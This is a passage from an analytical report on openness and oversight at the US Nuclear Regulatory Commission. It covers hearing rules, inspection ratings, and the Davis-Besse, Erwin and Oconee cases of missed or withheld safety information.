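Some of the best evidence on how openness affects deliberation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. For years, most of its members believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve disclosed that it still had transcripts, and the committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that transcripts would be published.

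In "Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent" (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used the transcripts to identify when members voiced disagreement with the interest-rate policy proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Members were less likely to voice dissent after the change. This fits the fear that officials who expect an audience will avoid taking controversial positions.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found more mixed results in "Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC" (2018). They used software to sort the committee's discussions under Greenspan by topic, and compared newcomers with veterans before and after 1993. Publicity should have affected newcomers more, because they had more of a reputation to build. Newcomers began to cite more figures and cover more subjects when the committee discussed the economy, but they spoke up less often and engaged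 less with their colleagues when it discussed interest rates. They also gained influence over what others went on to discuss. Hansen and his colleagues took this as a sign that better preparation outweighed the extra conformity, but they did not show that the committee set better interest rates.

Prat's earlier article, "The Wrong Kind of Transparency" (2005), helps explain how publicity could do harm. It distinguishes between showing what an official does and showing how the decision turns out. If people can see the results, an official who wants to look competent has reason to work for good ones. If they can see only the action, she may ignore what she knows and do whatever a competent official would usually do.

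Suppose, for example, that 80% of reactors with a certain fault are safe to run. Half of the officials are experts who can always tell which ones are safe, and the other half are right 60% of the time. If all of them follow their own judgement, the experts order a shutdown in 20% of cases and the non-experts in 44%. An outsider who sees only the decision will think there is a 31% chance that an expert made it if the reactor was shut down, and a 59% chance if it was kept running. Any official who cares about her reputation therefore has a reason to let the reactor run. But when a non-expert thinks a reactor is unsafe, there is a 27% chance that she is right, which may be ample reason to shut it down.

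Publishing results would remove much of this problem, but in nuclear safety results arrive slowly. A bad decision may cause no accident for decades, or ever, so outsiders can judge little except the action and the reasons for it. Prat also assumes that the official wants only to look competent. If she instead wants to please a reactor owner, outsiders need to see what she did, because a favour may have no visible consequence.

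The Federal Reserve's experience applies only imperfectly to the NRC. The Fed's committee has no licence applicants, and its transcripts are published five years later, whereas the public can watch an open Commission meeting as it happens. Still, these studies make the collegiality complaint more credible than the NRC's own evidence did in 1999. They also support using the voting records rather than a strict ban on private talk, since commissioners can discuss ideas privately and still have to sign their reasons.

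### How an outsider gets a hearing

Someone who wants to challenge a licence can petition for a hearing before an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, normally a panel of three judges that includes legal and technical experts. The petitioner must show standing, meaning a personal stake that the licence could harm. In reactor cases, boards have often presumed standing for people who live within about 50 miles of the plant. The petitioner must also offer at least one admissible "contention", a specific dispute with the application backed by facts or expert opinion, so general opposition to nuclear power is not enough. At Turkey Point, a neighbour might have argued that the company had failed to run its old heat model at 104°F, or that the new model's assumptions were wrong.

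The Sunshine Act also amended the Administrative Procedure Act to ban off-the-record contact about the merits of a case in a formal hearing. The ban applies to anyone outside the agency with an interest in the case, and to the people who will decide it. It begins no later than the notice of hearing, or sooner for anyone who knows a notice is coming. A decision-maker who receives a private message must put it in the public record, and a party that knowingly breaks the ban can lose its case. The NRC has its own rules on such contacts, and its 1999 notice warned that commissioners who meet an interested party alone must be ready to cut the conversation short. These rules protect the decision in a contested case, but they don't cover ordinary calls between a company and the staff engineers who review its application.

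Admission also determines who can go to court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (June 2025), a dispute over a private store for nuclear waste, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that only parties to a licensing proceeding can challenge the resulting licence. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025) explains that some of the challengers had sought admission and failed, while others had only sent comments and letters. Reading the docket, attending meetings and commenting on an application therefore don't give a person the right to sue. The NRC first decides whether to admit someone, but a person it turns away can appeal the refusal.

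### Faster hearings since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which Congress passed to speed up nuclear licensing, gave the NRC two years from accepting an application to finish its public hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to complete licensing within 12 to 18 months or faster, although hearings had generally taken much longer.

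Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) reports that the NRC began by rescinding a "discrete number" of procedural rules in November 2025, including some for hearings, because it found they duplicated or conflicted with other law. The agency made the change effective immediately, as it had with its 1985 definition of a meeting.

The NRC then turned to mandatory hearings, which federal law requires for new reactors even if nobody objects. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for conducting these hearings, effective May 15. They have traditionally come after the staff's technical review, to confirm that it was adequate. A June proposal would move them toward the start of the review and use them more for public engagement, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026).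 The public could then raise concerns while the staff still had time to act on them, but the hearing couldn't confirm that the review was adequate because the staff would have barely begun it.

For contested cases, the NRC published a proposal in March, NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, and the final rule on November 3. The rule applies to cases announced from December 3, 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls it the most significant change to the agency's hearing procedures since 2004. It sets up three tracks:

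| Track | Typical cases | Expected length of hearing process |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without a pre-approved design | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Focused | Licence renewals and most amendments | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Certain power increases and other narrow changes | Under 6 months |

In response to public comments, the NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which would have hurt small groups. It also dropped a plan to make petitioners argue the merits of their contentions before a board had admitted them. The test for standing stays the same, but petitioners now have to name the legal requirement behind each contention and say whether the application leaves something out or handles it inadequately.

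The rule also ends the staff's duty to compile a hearing file, which brought together the application, the agency's reports and relevant correspondence. Much of that material should still be in ADAMS, but opponents will have to find it themselves. Nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications are exempt from disclosure, as was already common practice.

The timing of hearings may matter more. A hearing will now begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, told reporters that the hearing would finish no later than the staff's technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Each case will have a standard completion date, after which a contention that raises a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. If the staff's final review reveals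 a problem late, opponents may have to pass that test before a board will hear them. The NRC defends the rule by arguing that hearings often dragged on for years and that a company with a sound application gains nothing from the wait. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, maintains that the rule preserves public participation.

### The Commission's independence since 2025

Presidents have traditionally left NRC commissioners in office until their terms end. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. An executive order that February had already required independent agencies to submit significant draft regulations for White House review. The Sunshine Act does not open that review to the public, because no multi-member commission conducts it.

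The Commission had five members again by January 2026 and was still publishing their votes. Those records would show a change of position, but a commissioner who changed a vote for fear of dismissal would be unlikely to say so on the vote sheet. At least one commissioner, Bradley Crowell, has kept criticising in public. He told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

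In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support commercial applications with analysis and test data from reactor projects at the Energy and Defense Departments. Some commenters feared that classified data could put part of the evidence beyond civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and it added language to the rule clarifying that safety standards had not changed. But a company could now submit results to the NRC from the Energy Department's pilot programme, whose safety reviews took place outside the NRC's docket and hearings.

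## Published inspection findings

Licensing hearings cover what a company is allowed to do. Outsiders depend mostly on the NRC's inspectors to learn what is happening inside a running reactor.

Since April 2000, those inspectors have worked under the Reactor Oversight Process. It replaced periodic grades that had a reputation for being inconsistent, subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). At least two resident inspectors work at each plant, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection. Before the recent cuts, routine inspection took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. The NRC publishes its assessment of each plant every year and holds a public meeting about it. It also publishes the inspection reports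 but withholds the details of security findings.

### How a fault gets its colour

An NRC inspector who finds that a company fell short of a requirement or standard first decides whether the lapse is more than minor. Companies must correct minor violations too, but the NRC doesn't routinely mention them in its reports. It records more serious lapses as inspection findings and gives each one a colour. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the lapse raised the yearly chance of core damage, meaning severe overheating of the reactor's fuel.

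| Colour | Safety significance | Increase in yearly chance of core damage | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Under 1 in a million | The company fixes the problem and routine inspection continues |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 to 10 in a million | Inspectors return to check the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | Substantial | 10 to 100 in a million | A broader extra inspection |
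| Red | High | Over 100 in a million | A plant-wide inspection that involves senior NRC managers |

The NRC determines the consequences of findings from a published table called the Action Matrix. Its five columns run from routine inspection to performance so poor that the NRC will not let the plant operate. A plant's column depends on its inspection findings and on performance indicators that the company reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. In 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the best category, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026).

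Suppose that poor maintenance leaves a backup cooling pump unable to start for 73 days, a fifth of a year, before an NRC inspector notices. With the pump working, the plant's chance of core damage is 20 in a million per year. Without it, the chance is 50 in a million. Since the fault lasted a fifth of the year, the increase is

(50 − 20) × 73/365 = 6 in a million.

The NRC therefore sends the company a preliminary White rating and explains its calculation. The company can accept the rating, reply in writing or ask for a conference with the staff, which the public can normally watch. The company might argue that operators could have started the pump by hand. If the NRC agrees that they would have succeeded nine times out of ten, the added risk falls to a tenth of the original estimate, or 0.6 in a million, and the finding becomes Green. If the NRC thinks they would have succeeded half the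 time, the added risk is 3 in a million and the finding stays White.

So the colour depends on whether the operators' chance of success was above about 83%, which nobody can measure precisely. An outsider who suspects leniency should look at the estimate of that chance and the reasons for it, which matter more than the colour.

If the finding stays White, the plant moves from the first column to the second, and inspectors return to check that the company understood what went wrong. If it becomes Green, the company repairs the pump and gets no extra inspection. If the pump had been broken all year, the increase would have been 30 in a million and the finding would have been Yellow.

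A company can appeal a final rating, but neighbours who think the rating is too mild cannot. They can instead petition the NRC to take enforcement action, as Saporito did over Turkey Point.

A recent White finding involved V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina. According to NukeWorker's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (2026), the plant's owner had failed since 2017, a period of more than eight years, to plan or carry out preventive maintenance on a valve linkage for an emergency pump. NRC inspectors examined the problem between November 2025 and March 2026, and the agency made the rating final on June 29.

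### Looking for leniency

Because every plant gets the same kind of rating, outsiders can compare regions and owners. In September 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the number of low-level findings and violations that each of the NRC's four regional offices recorded between 2000 and 2012. The West had the fewest reactors but the most low-level violations, with more than two and a half times as many per reactor as the Southeast, according to *Nuclear Power Plants*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

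CBS News reported that GAO doubted that real differences in performance explained the gap. GAO thought regional offices were probably interpreting the rules differently, perhaps because low-level violations got little review. It also considered that reactors in the Southeast may have been better run, since companies there often owned several plants and could share good maintenance practices. The NRC had never fully studied the reasons for the gap, so GAO concluded that the agency could not ensure objective and consistent oversight.

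The NRC then ran a better test, which removed the effect of differences between plants. It gave staff from headquarters and all four regions an exercise in identifying lapses and judging their significance. According to a GAO follow-up, the agency confirmed in December 2014 that its regions were applying some of the guidance differently. It trained inspectors in 2015, and the regions became more consistent.

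They became more alike as the number of Green findings fell. The count can fall because plants become safer or because inspectors become more lenient, and the NRC's data offer a way to distinguish the two. An inspector can hardly ignore a fault that makes a pump fail or a reactor trip. Other faults are recorded only if an inspector looks for them and judges them more than minor. If the only change was that plants became safer, findings of both kinds should have fallen by similar amounts.

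According to the NRC, self-revealing Green findings fell by 25% to 50% over about 20 years. Inspector-identified findings fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose more sharply through 2024. Covid restrictions on inspections explain the low point in 2020 and some of the recovery. NRC staff also acknowledge that these findings depend more on how inspectors interpret the threshold, and that new examples of minor issues in 2019 affected the count. So at least part of the decline probably came from inspectors recording less. That could mean they had become too lenient, or that they had stopped writing up trivial problems.

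None of this shows whether companies influenced the inspectors. Gordon and Hafer tested one way they might in *Flexing Muscle* (2005). They argue that a company can use heavy political spending to warn regulators that it is willing to fight their decisions through politicians. An agency that expects a fight over every violation may look for fewer of them. The company doesn't have to ask for anything, so there may be no phone call or letter for outsiders to find.

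Gordon and Hafer derive two predictions from their mathematical model. The first is that large donors will comply less with the rules than small donors, yet face less monitoring by the agency. The second is that companies with problems the public can already see will cut their political spending. To test these predictions, they matched NRC inspection data for 63 privately operated nuclear plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong support for the first and qualified support for the second.

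Gordon and Hafer found that big donors complied less well. This counts against the explanation that big donors, which are often big companies, need less inspection because they may have more experienced staff. A harder problem is that compliance data come largely from inspections, so how closely the NRC looks can affect how compliant a plant appears. Their data also predate much of the present system. The study is good evidence that political spending and lighter inspection went together, but weaker evidence that one caused the other. It could not have been done without public records of both spending and inspections.

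### Davis-Besse

Comparisons like these work only for problems that inspectors have noticed and recorded. Inspectors missed a very large problem at Davis-Besse, a plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio.

The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. In 2001, operators of other plants found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. That August, the NRC published a bulletin asking owners what they had done to check for such cracks. It wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year.

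NRC staff prepared an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by December 31, 2001. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, resisted, according to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group. The company said the reactor could run safely until it stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16.

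On March 5, workers found a football-sized hole in the reactor lid, according to NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The lining did not burst, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) ranks the discovery as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

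The NRC's inspector general investigated the delay and reported on December 30, 2002. The main conclusion, according to the construction-industry magazine ENR, was that the staff had allowed about six more weeks largely out of concern about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. Chairman Richard Meserve, replying for the NRC (2003), called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". He argued that the staff had been prudent to prepare the order in case they needed it, but that events had made it unnecessary.

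If the inspector general was right, the staff compromised safety by granting a delay the company had pressed for. But the staff may also have sincerely believed that six weeks added little risk. Carpenter and Moss require a repeated pattern for capture, and this was one decision. The hole in the reactor's lid had already been growing for years, but the delay kept the reactor running longer with the lid badly damaged.

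Before March 2002, anyone could read in the bulletin that the NRC wanted vulnerable plants inspected by the end of 2001. An attentive reader could also have worked out that Davis-Besse would miss that date. But the order was only a draft, and the NRC had not published its staff's reasons for wanting an earlier shutdown. GAO later found that the NRC generally hadn't documented how it applied its own guidance when it allowed the delay. The staff did not set out their full technical reasoning until December 2002, a year after the decision.

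FirstEnergy had also answered the bulletin in formal letters, and some of what it told the NRC about its past inspections was false. In a 2006 settlement with federal prosecutors, it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that the government could prove employees had knowingly misled the agency. A docket makes false statements easier to find later, but a reader in 2001 had nothing to check the company's statements against.

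The best evidence was inside the plant. GAO (2004) reproduces a photograph of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid, which a resident inspector saw during the refuelling shutdown of 2000. Inspectors also knew that boric acid was clogging air filters. According to GAO, they didn't recognise what these signs could mean and didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

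So readers got no warning from the published ratings. They can argue that a White finding should have been Yellow only if an inspector wrote the finding in the first place. Publishing the photograph might have helped, since engineers elsewhere already knew that boric acid could corrode steel. But the photograph was in the company's internal records, which normally stay off the docket.

The public record was much better afterwards. The NRC published a special inspection team's report (NRC, 2002) in May and a review of its own mistakes that autumn. It gave the plant a Red rating in 2003, more than a year after workers found the hole, and later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million. Davis-Besse stayed shut until March 2004. GAO and others used this record to work out how the NRC had failed, which may have helped prevent a repeat, but the record came too late to affect the decision about the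 shutdown date.

### Fewer inspections and fewer findings

The NRC has since cut its inspections, mostly in response to the ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300. In July 2025, it told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks under each procedure rather than the average. In February 2026, its staff proposed further cuts. Together with the earlier cuts and a separate security plan, these would reduce routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

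Their strongest evidence is that plants have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led toward core damage has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Emergency shutdowns have roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. Inspectors have little discretion over either number, so these declines are more convincing than a fall in findings would be. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) reports that Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that many of the inspections "don't yield a lot of safety benefit". An unnamed colleague pointed out that NRC inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find".

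The commissioners approved the plan on March 25, with changes recorded in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Staff had proposed ending routine team inspections of how companies find and fix their own problems, but the commissioners kept them and made them smaller and less frequent. They also cut engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year at each site, further than staff had proposed. Staff wanted one 175-hour inspection every year, and the commissioners chose one every three years. That averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of almost 80%.

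The staff had listed yearly engineering inspections among the safeguards that made the other cuts acceptable. The published votes show that at least one commissioner agreed. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) approved the overall plan but wanted to keep the yearly inspections. He explained that engineering inspections mostly produce Green findings because they are meant to determine how close equipment is to failing.

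White findings now have lighter consequences too. Under a decision of January 26, also titled *Staff Requirements* (NRC, 2026), a White finding no longer counts in the Action Matrix if the company identified the problem itself, although inspectors still follow it up. Several White results can no longer add up to move a plant from the second column to the third. The first change sensibly rewards companies for looking for their own faults, but it also gives them a reason to argue about who found a fault. In the pump example, the plant would stay in the first column if the company could show that its own staff had noticed the fault before the inspector did.

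A change to Green findings, the lowest rating, will affect the public record more. Until 2026, an inspector could record a Green finding for a lapse that might have led to something worse. The NRC's *Power Reactor Inspection Reports* (2026), which took effect on May 18, generally requires some "actual impact", such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not do its job. A fault that reduces a safety margin but leaves the equipment usable normally counts as minor, so it will not appear as a finding.

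NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* gives a reasonable defence of this change. Under the old test, a harmless arithmetic error and a broken pump could both be rated Green, so the rating gave the public little information. Inspectors also had to interpret vague phrases such as "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern". A clearer test should reduce the regional differences that GAO found. Inspectors can still record a serious loss of margin or a recurring problem if headquarters agrees.

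Inspectors will also list "noteworthy" company repair records in their public reports, with a number and a brief description of each issue. Marzano specifically asked for this information to be public. The list gives outsiders a lead, but it does not assign a rating, and the company normally keeps the repair record itself.

In 2000, Davis-Besse had rust deposits, but the reactor was running normally and nobody knew about the hole. Under the new rule, an inspector who wanted to write up the deposits might have struggled to show actual impact, and would probably have needed headquarters to agree that the loss of margin was serious. The 2026 plan also reduces the hours for checking boric acid corrosion. The staff based that cut on inspectors' views and the industry's recent performance, but the hole at Davis-Besse grew for years while the plant appeared to be performing well. Companies do know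 far more about the problem now than they did in 2000.

Outsiders will also find it harder to repeat GAO's study, because it relied on counts of low-level findings and the staff expect to publish fewer of them. If the regions report similar numbers in future, that could mean they have become consistent, or that the differences are now in minor violations that outsiders cannot count. The staff warned that fewer findings could reduce confidence in the programme's transparency.

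The NRC made these changes fairly openly. It held public meetings on them in 2025, including one in October with the Nuclear Energy Institute. NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Rebaselining Public Meeting* records a long discussion there of the threshold for findings. The industry's written requests have ADAMS numbers, and the staff listed responsiveness to industry feedback as an advantage of the plan. Congress and the president had also demanded lighter oversight, so it is hard to say how much the companies' influence mattered. Whatever their influence, outsiders could read the proposal and object to it.

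The main internal objection, a formal disagreement with the new threshold, is in a nonpublic attachment to the staff paper. The public sign-off sheet at the end of the paper marks the head of Region III, the office that oversees Davis-Besse, as not concurring. In September 2026, a letter to the NRC's chairman, posted on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), requested staff non-concurrences and gave the agency 15 days to reply.

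## When the NRC withheld safety information on security grounds

Some safety records are dangerous to publish. A drawing that marks the only two pipes feeding a reactor's emergency cooling could help an outside engineer find a weakness in the design, but it could also show a saboteur where to put a bomb. Agencies can also cite security to hide a late repair or an embarrassing decision, and outsiders who can't read the record will struggle to tell whether the secrecy is justified.

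In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the NRC took its whole website offline, then restored much of it as staff reviewed the contents. In October 2004, it closed its online document library for another review and reopened it in stages. An internal guide, Pierson's *Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information from the Public* (2005), cites a March 2002 memo in which the White House asked agencies to protect sensitive information about homeland security.

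Most of the records at issue were not classified. The law separately protects details of a plant's guards, alarms and defences as Safeguards Information. The NRC also has a much looser category, Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information, for other records whose release it thinks could do harm. Staff have often marked these records "Official Use Only".

According to Pierson's guide, facts that seem harmless alone could help a terrorist who combines them. One letter might give the date of a uranium shipment, another the gate it will use, and a third the hours when that gate has a single guard. The danger is real, but almost any document could be part of some harmful combination, so an agency could use this argument to withhold almost anything.

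### The spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services (NFS), in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium, which is concentrated enough for use in weapons. In 2004, it also began diluting surplus government uranium into fuel for ordinary power plants. NFS and BWX Technologies, in Lynchburg, Virginia, were then the only companies with NRC licences for this work. Their sites could together store 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of weapons, according to Project On Government Oversight's *GAO Report*.

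In May 2004, the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors told the NRC that public documents about the two companies could, taken together, reveal weaknesses in their security. That August, the NRC designated nearly all papers about the companies' naval work Official Use Only and removed 1,740 documents from its public archive. It also kept the policy secret. Pierson's guide suggests telling members of the public who already had copies that they did not have to return them, but that the NRC would prefer they destroy them.

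If enough uranium solution collects in a compact shape, a chain reaction, called a criticality, can start and give anyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation. Plants guard against this by keeping the solution in narrow pipes and tanks.

In March 2006, NFS workers drained some filters inside an unused glovebox (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves) so they could move it, but did not reseal the system tightly. On March 6, operators sent highly enriched uranium solution through the connected pipe. About 35 litres leaked into the glovebox, then ran through its drains onto the floor. According to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, a supervisor discovered the leak when he saw yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway.

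A criticality accident could have happened in the glovebox or in an elevator pit in the floor. None did, but the transfer involved more than enough solution to cause one under different circumstances, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007). At least one worker would probably have received enough radiation to cause acute illness or death. Workers had reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before the spill, but their supervisors had assumed it was natural uranium left over from a test.

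The NRC sent a special inspection team, and the diluting operation stayed shut for about seven months while inspectors checked that it was ready to restart. Tennessee's radiation agency received the team's report, and an NRC inspector spoke to the mayor of Erwin. The NRC also reported the spill to an international database without naming the plant, but it did not tell the public.

In February 2007, the NRC issued an order based on a mediated settlement with NFS. The company had to hire outside experts to assess its safety culture, repeat the assessment about two years later, and improve its control over changes to equipment. In return, the NRC agreed not to cite a series of violations, including those behind the spill, and it imposed no fine. Both sides acknowledged that earlier enforcement had failed to stop the company from repeating violations, which was a reasonable argument for trying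 a different approach.

Anyone adversely affected by the order had 20 days to request a hearing. But the NRC had marked the order Official Use Only, so the public could not find out about it, as Wald (2007) reported in *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*. The decision to drop the violations, whether or not it was justified, accommodated the plant's operator without public scrutiny.

### How the secrecy ended

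The public learned of the spill in spring 2007, about 13 months after it happened, through the NRC's annual report to Congress on its most serious events. The commissioners took a special vote to name the plant, according to CBS News.

On May 30, the commissioners met privately with NRC staff and NFS executives. The transcript, the NRC's *Discussion of Security Issues* (2007), records their surprise at how much the staff had withheld. Commissioner Merrifield did not see why the NRC's enforcement process should be secret when everyone knew that NFS supplied the Navy. Commissioner McGaffigan complained that the NRC had licensed the diluting operation in the open, only for it to go "into the dark" once enforcement began. He did not want to publish anything that would help a terrorist, but he considered that "entirely separate" from dealing with the spill. Eight years earlier, Merrifield and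 McGaffigan had proposed letting commissioners hold more of their discussions in private.

Commissioner Jaczko said the 2004 arrangement had exempted the diluting operation, where the spill occurred, and Pierson's guide contains the same exemption. If he was right, the staff had withheld more than their own policy required. The NRC's chairman nevertheless defended the label in Klein (2007), a letter to Congress, arguing that the records described how the company handled highly enriched uranium inside a high-security area.

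The transcript also helps explain how the label spread. Michael Weber, who headed the NRC office responsible for nuclear materials, told the commissioners that the staff had partly relied on NFS's own markings, which followed guidance from the Energy Department. That department includes Naval Reactors, which an NFS executive described as the company's primary customer. So NFS, guided by its main customer's department, was helping to decide what the public could read about its own regulation. By contrast, it would have needed a sworn statement to protect a trade secret under section 2.390.

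Weber added that there had been no "large outcry" when the documents disappeared in 2004. The lack of outcry is weak evidence that nobody minded, because the NRC had not published the policy.

Little of this looks like a plan to protect the company or the agency. Staff had doubted from the start that the policy should be so broad, and McGaffigan thought the NRC's vigorous response to the spill made "a good story". Timothy Lindstrom, an NFS vice president, later told reporters that the company would push to make any similar event public. He risked little by saying so then, but there is no sign that NFS had asked for the secrecy.

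On July 3, leading members of the House energy committee from both parties wrote to the NRC. The Democrats, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, agreed that it should withhold sensitive security information but argued that it had withheld far more than that. The Republicans, Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, reminded the NRC that the Atomic Energy Act gives people affected by a licence amendment the right to request a hearing. Klein conceded in his reply that the agency had not explicitly considered hearing rights when it adopted the policy. The agency had continued to announce some major licensing decisions, such as the renewal of BWX Technologies' licence, but not most amendments or proposed enforcement actions.

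The commissioners had already told staff to re-evaluate the policy. In July, the NRC published the full, unredacted February order in *Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc.; Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order* (2007), explaining that the order identified no current security issues. The lack of redactions makes it hard to believe that the secrecy had been necessary five months earlier.

The notice opened a new 20-day period for hearing requests. Six arrived, including one from a Sierra Club committee and one from a group called We the People, according to *NRC Staff's Response to Hearing Request* (2007). A licensing board took up the requests, but the order had been in force since February. A hearing could consider only whether to uphold it, so anyone who thought the NRC should have fined the company had little chance to argue for that.

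On August 31, the commissioners overturned the 2004 policy. By then the NRC had withheld about 1,900 documents produced since the start of 2004, according to its *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007). Staff were to publish the licensing actions, inspection reports, enforcement actions and other papers that outsiders would need to follow the agency's oversight, redacting only the sensitive passages. The review covered documents dated 2004 or later, so much of the archive taken offline in 2004 probably stayed offline.

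Dingell and Stupak welcomed the change. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007) put the number of withheld licence amendments at 45. Stupak still wanted the NRC to explain why it had not sought a fine. If the NRC had published the order in February, an outsider could have asked the same question then.

### The dam above Oconee

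The commissioners decided that their staff had been too cautious at Erwin. An NRC engineer accused officials of using security as a pretext at Oconee, a three-reactor plant near Seneca, South Carolina.

Jocassee Dam stands 11 miles upstream of the Oconee nuclear plant. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a flood that disables the cooling equipment can lead to a meltdown, as happened at three reactors at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. A 5-foot wall protects crucial safety equipment at Oconee, but the Huffington Post reported that the water could be as high as 16.8 feet if the dam failed completely. Analyses by the plant's owner, Duke Energy, had shown as far back as the early 1990s that the wall would be inadequate.

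These details come from a study that NRC staff completed in 2011 on the danger that dam failures pose to nuclear plants. The study also identified threats of varying significance at more than two dozen other sites. The NRC published it with large parts redacted.

In 2012, Richard Perkins, the study's lead author, complained to the NRC's inspector general, alleging that officials had falsely invoked security to justify the redactions, according to The Huffington Post's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*. On September 18, another NRC risk engineer, Lawrence Criscione, wrote to the agency's new chairman, Allison Macfarlane. In the subject line of the covering email, now public as the NRC's *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, he warned that a dam failure could lead to a "Fukushima scenario".

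The redactions had a plausible security rationale. The dam might be a more tempting target to an attacker who knew that destroying it could also disable three reactors. NRC staff had considered security well before the complaints. A list of records released by the NRC includes September 2008 slides for briefing the Department of Homeland Security on the dam. In May 2011, staff in Perkins's own division drafted a memo to the NRC's security office about how to handle information on dam failures. So officials did not invent the security concern in 2012 to answer the whistleblowers, though they could still have used it to withhold facts that were merely embarrassing to the agency.

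Much of the NRC's public response came through FOIA. In January 2013, it released a group of records listed in its *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2012-0127* (2013). One was an August 2008 letter that formally required Duke to provide information about flooding at Oconee, including from a failure of the dam. Others cover at least four closed meetings with Duke between August 2008 and June 2009. In an August 2009 paper, NRC staff explained why they were letting the plant keep running.

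The agency had known about the problem for years and had pressed Duke on it privately. That is consistent with a regulator working carefully through a hard technical question, but also with one letting a company operate for years behind a wall the agency knew might be too low. Readers needed the staff's reasoning to judge which it was, and much of that reasoning was not on the public docket.

One of the hidden disagreements at Oconee concerned how full the reservoir might be when the dam failed. The NRC was preparing a letter that accepted Duke's flood calculations as covering the worst case. An NRC staff member formally refused to agree because he did not think Duke had assumed a high enough water level. The NRC marked his objection "security related information", although a dispute over a lake's water level is mostly an engineering question. At Turkey Point, by contrast, outsiders could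 read the staff's questions about the company's heat model.

Some of the other redactions were unrelated to security. The NRC had withheld parts of an email from Criscione to a commissioner under the FOIA exemption for internal deliberation. After an appeal, it released those parts and an early draft proposal about dam failures.

PEER, a group that represents public employees who raise environmental concerns, quoted an NRC document it had obtained in 2013. According to that document, concerns about dam-failure flooding were unlikely to have "stood out" from the licensing documents alone. Outsiders therefore depended even more on the staff study that the NRC had redacted.

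Duke later proposed moving a backup power line and protecting embankments as part of the NRC's wider post-Fukushima review of flooding, according to ENR's *Duke Devising Contingency Shutdown Plan for Oconee Unit*.

The released records establish what the NRC knew and roughly when, but not whether anyone redacted the 2011 study in bad faith. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?* called on the inspector general to investigate that charge and publish the findings unredacted.

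### What outsiders learn about security inspections

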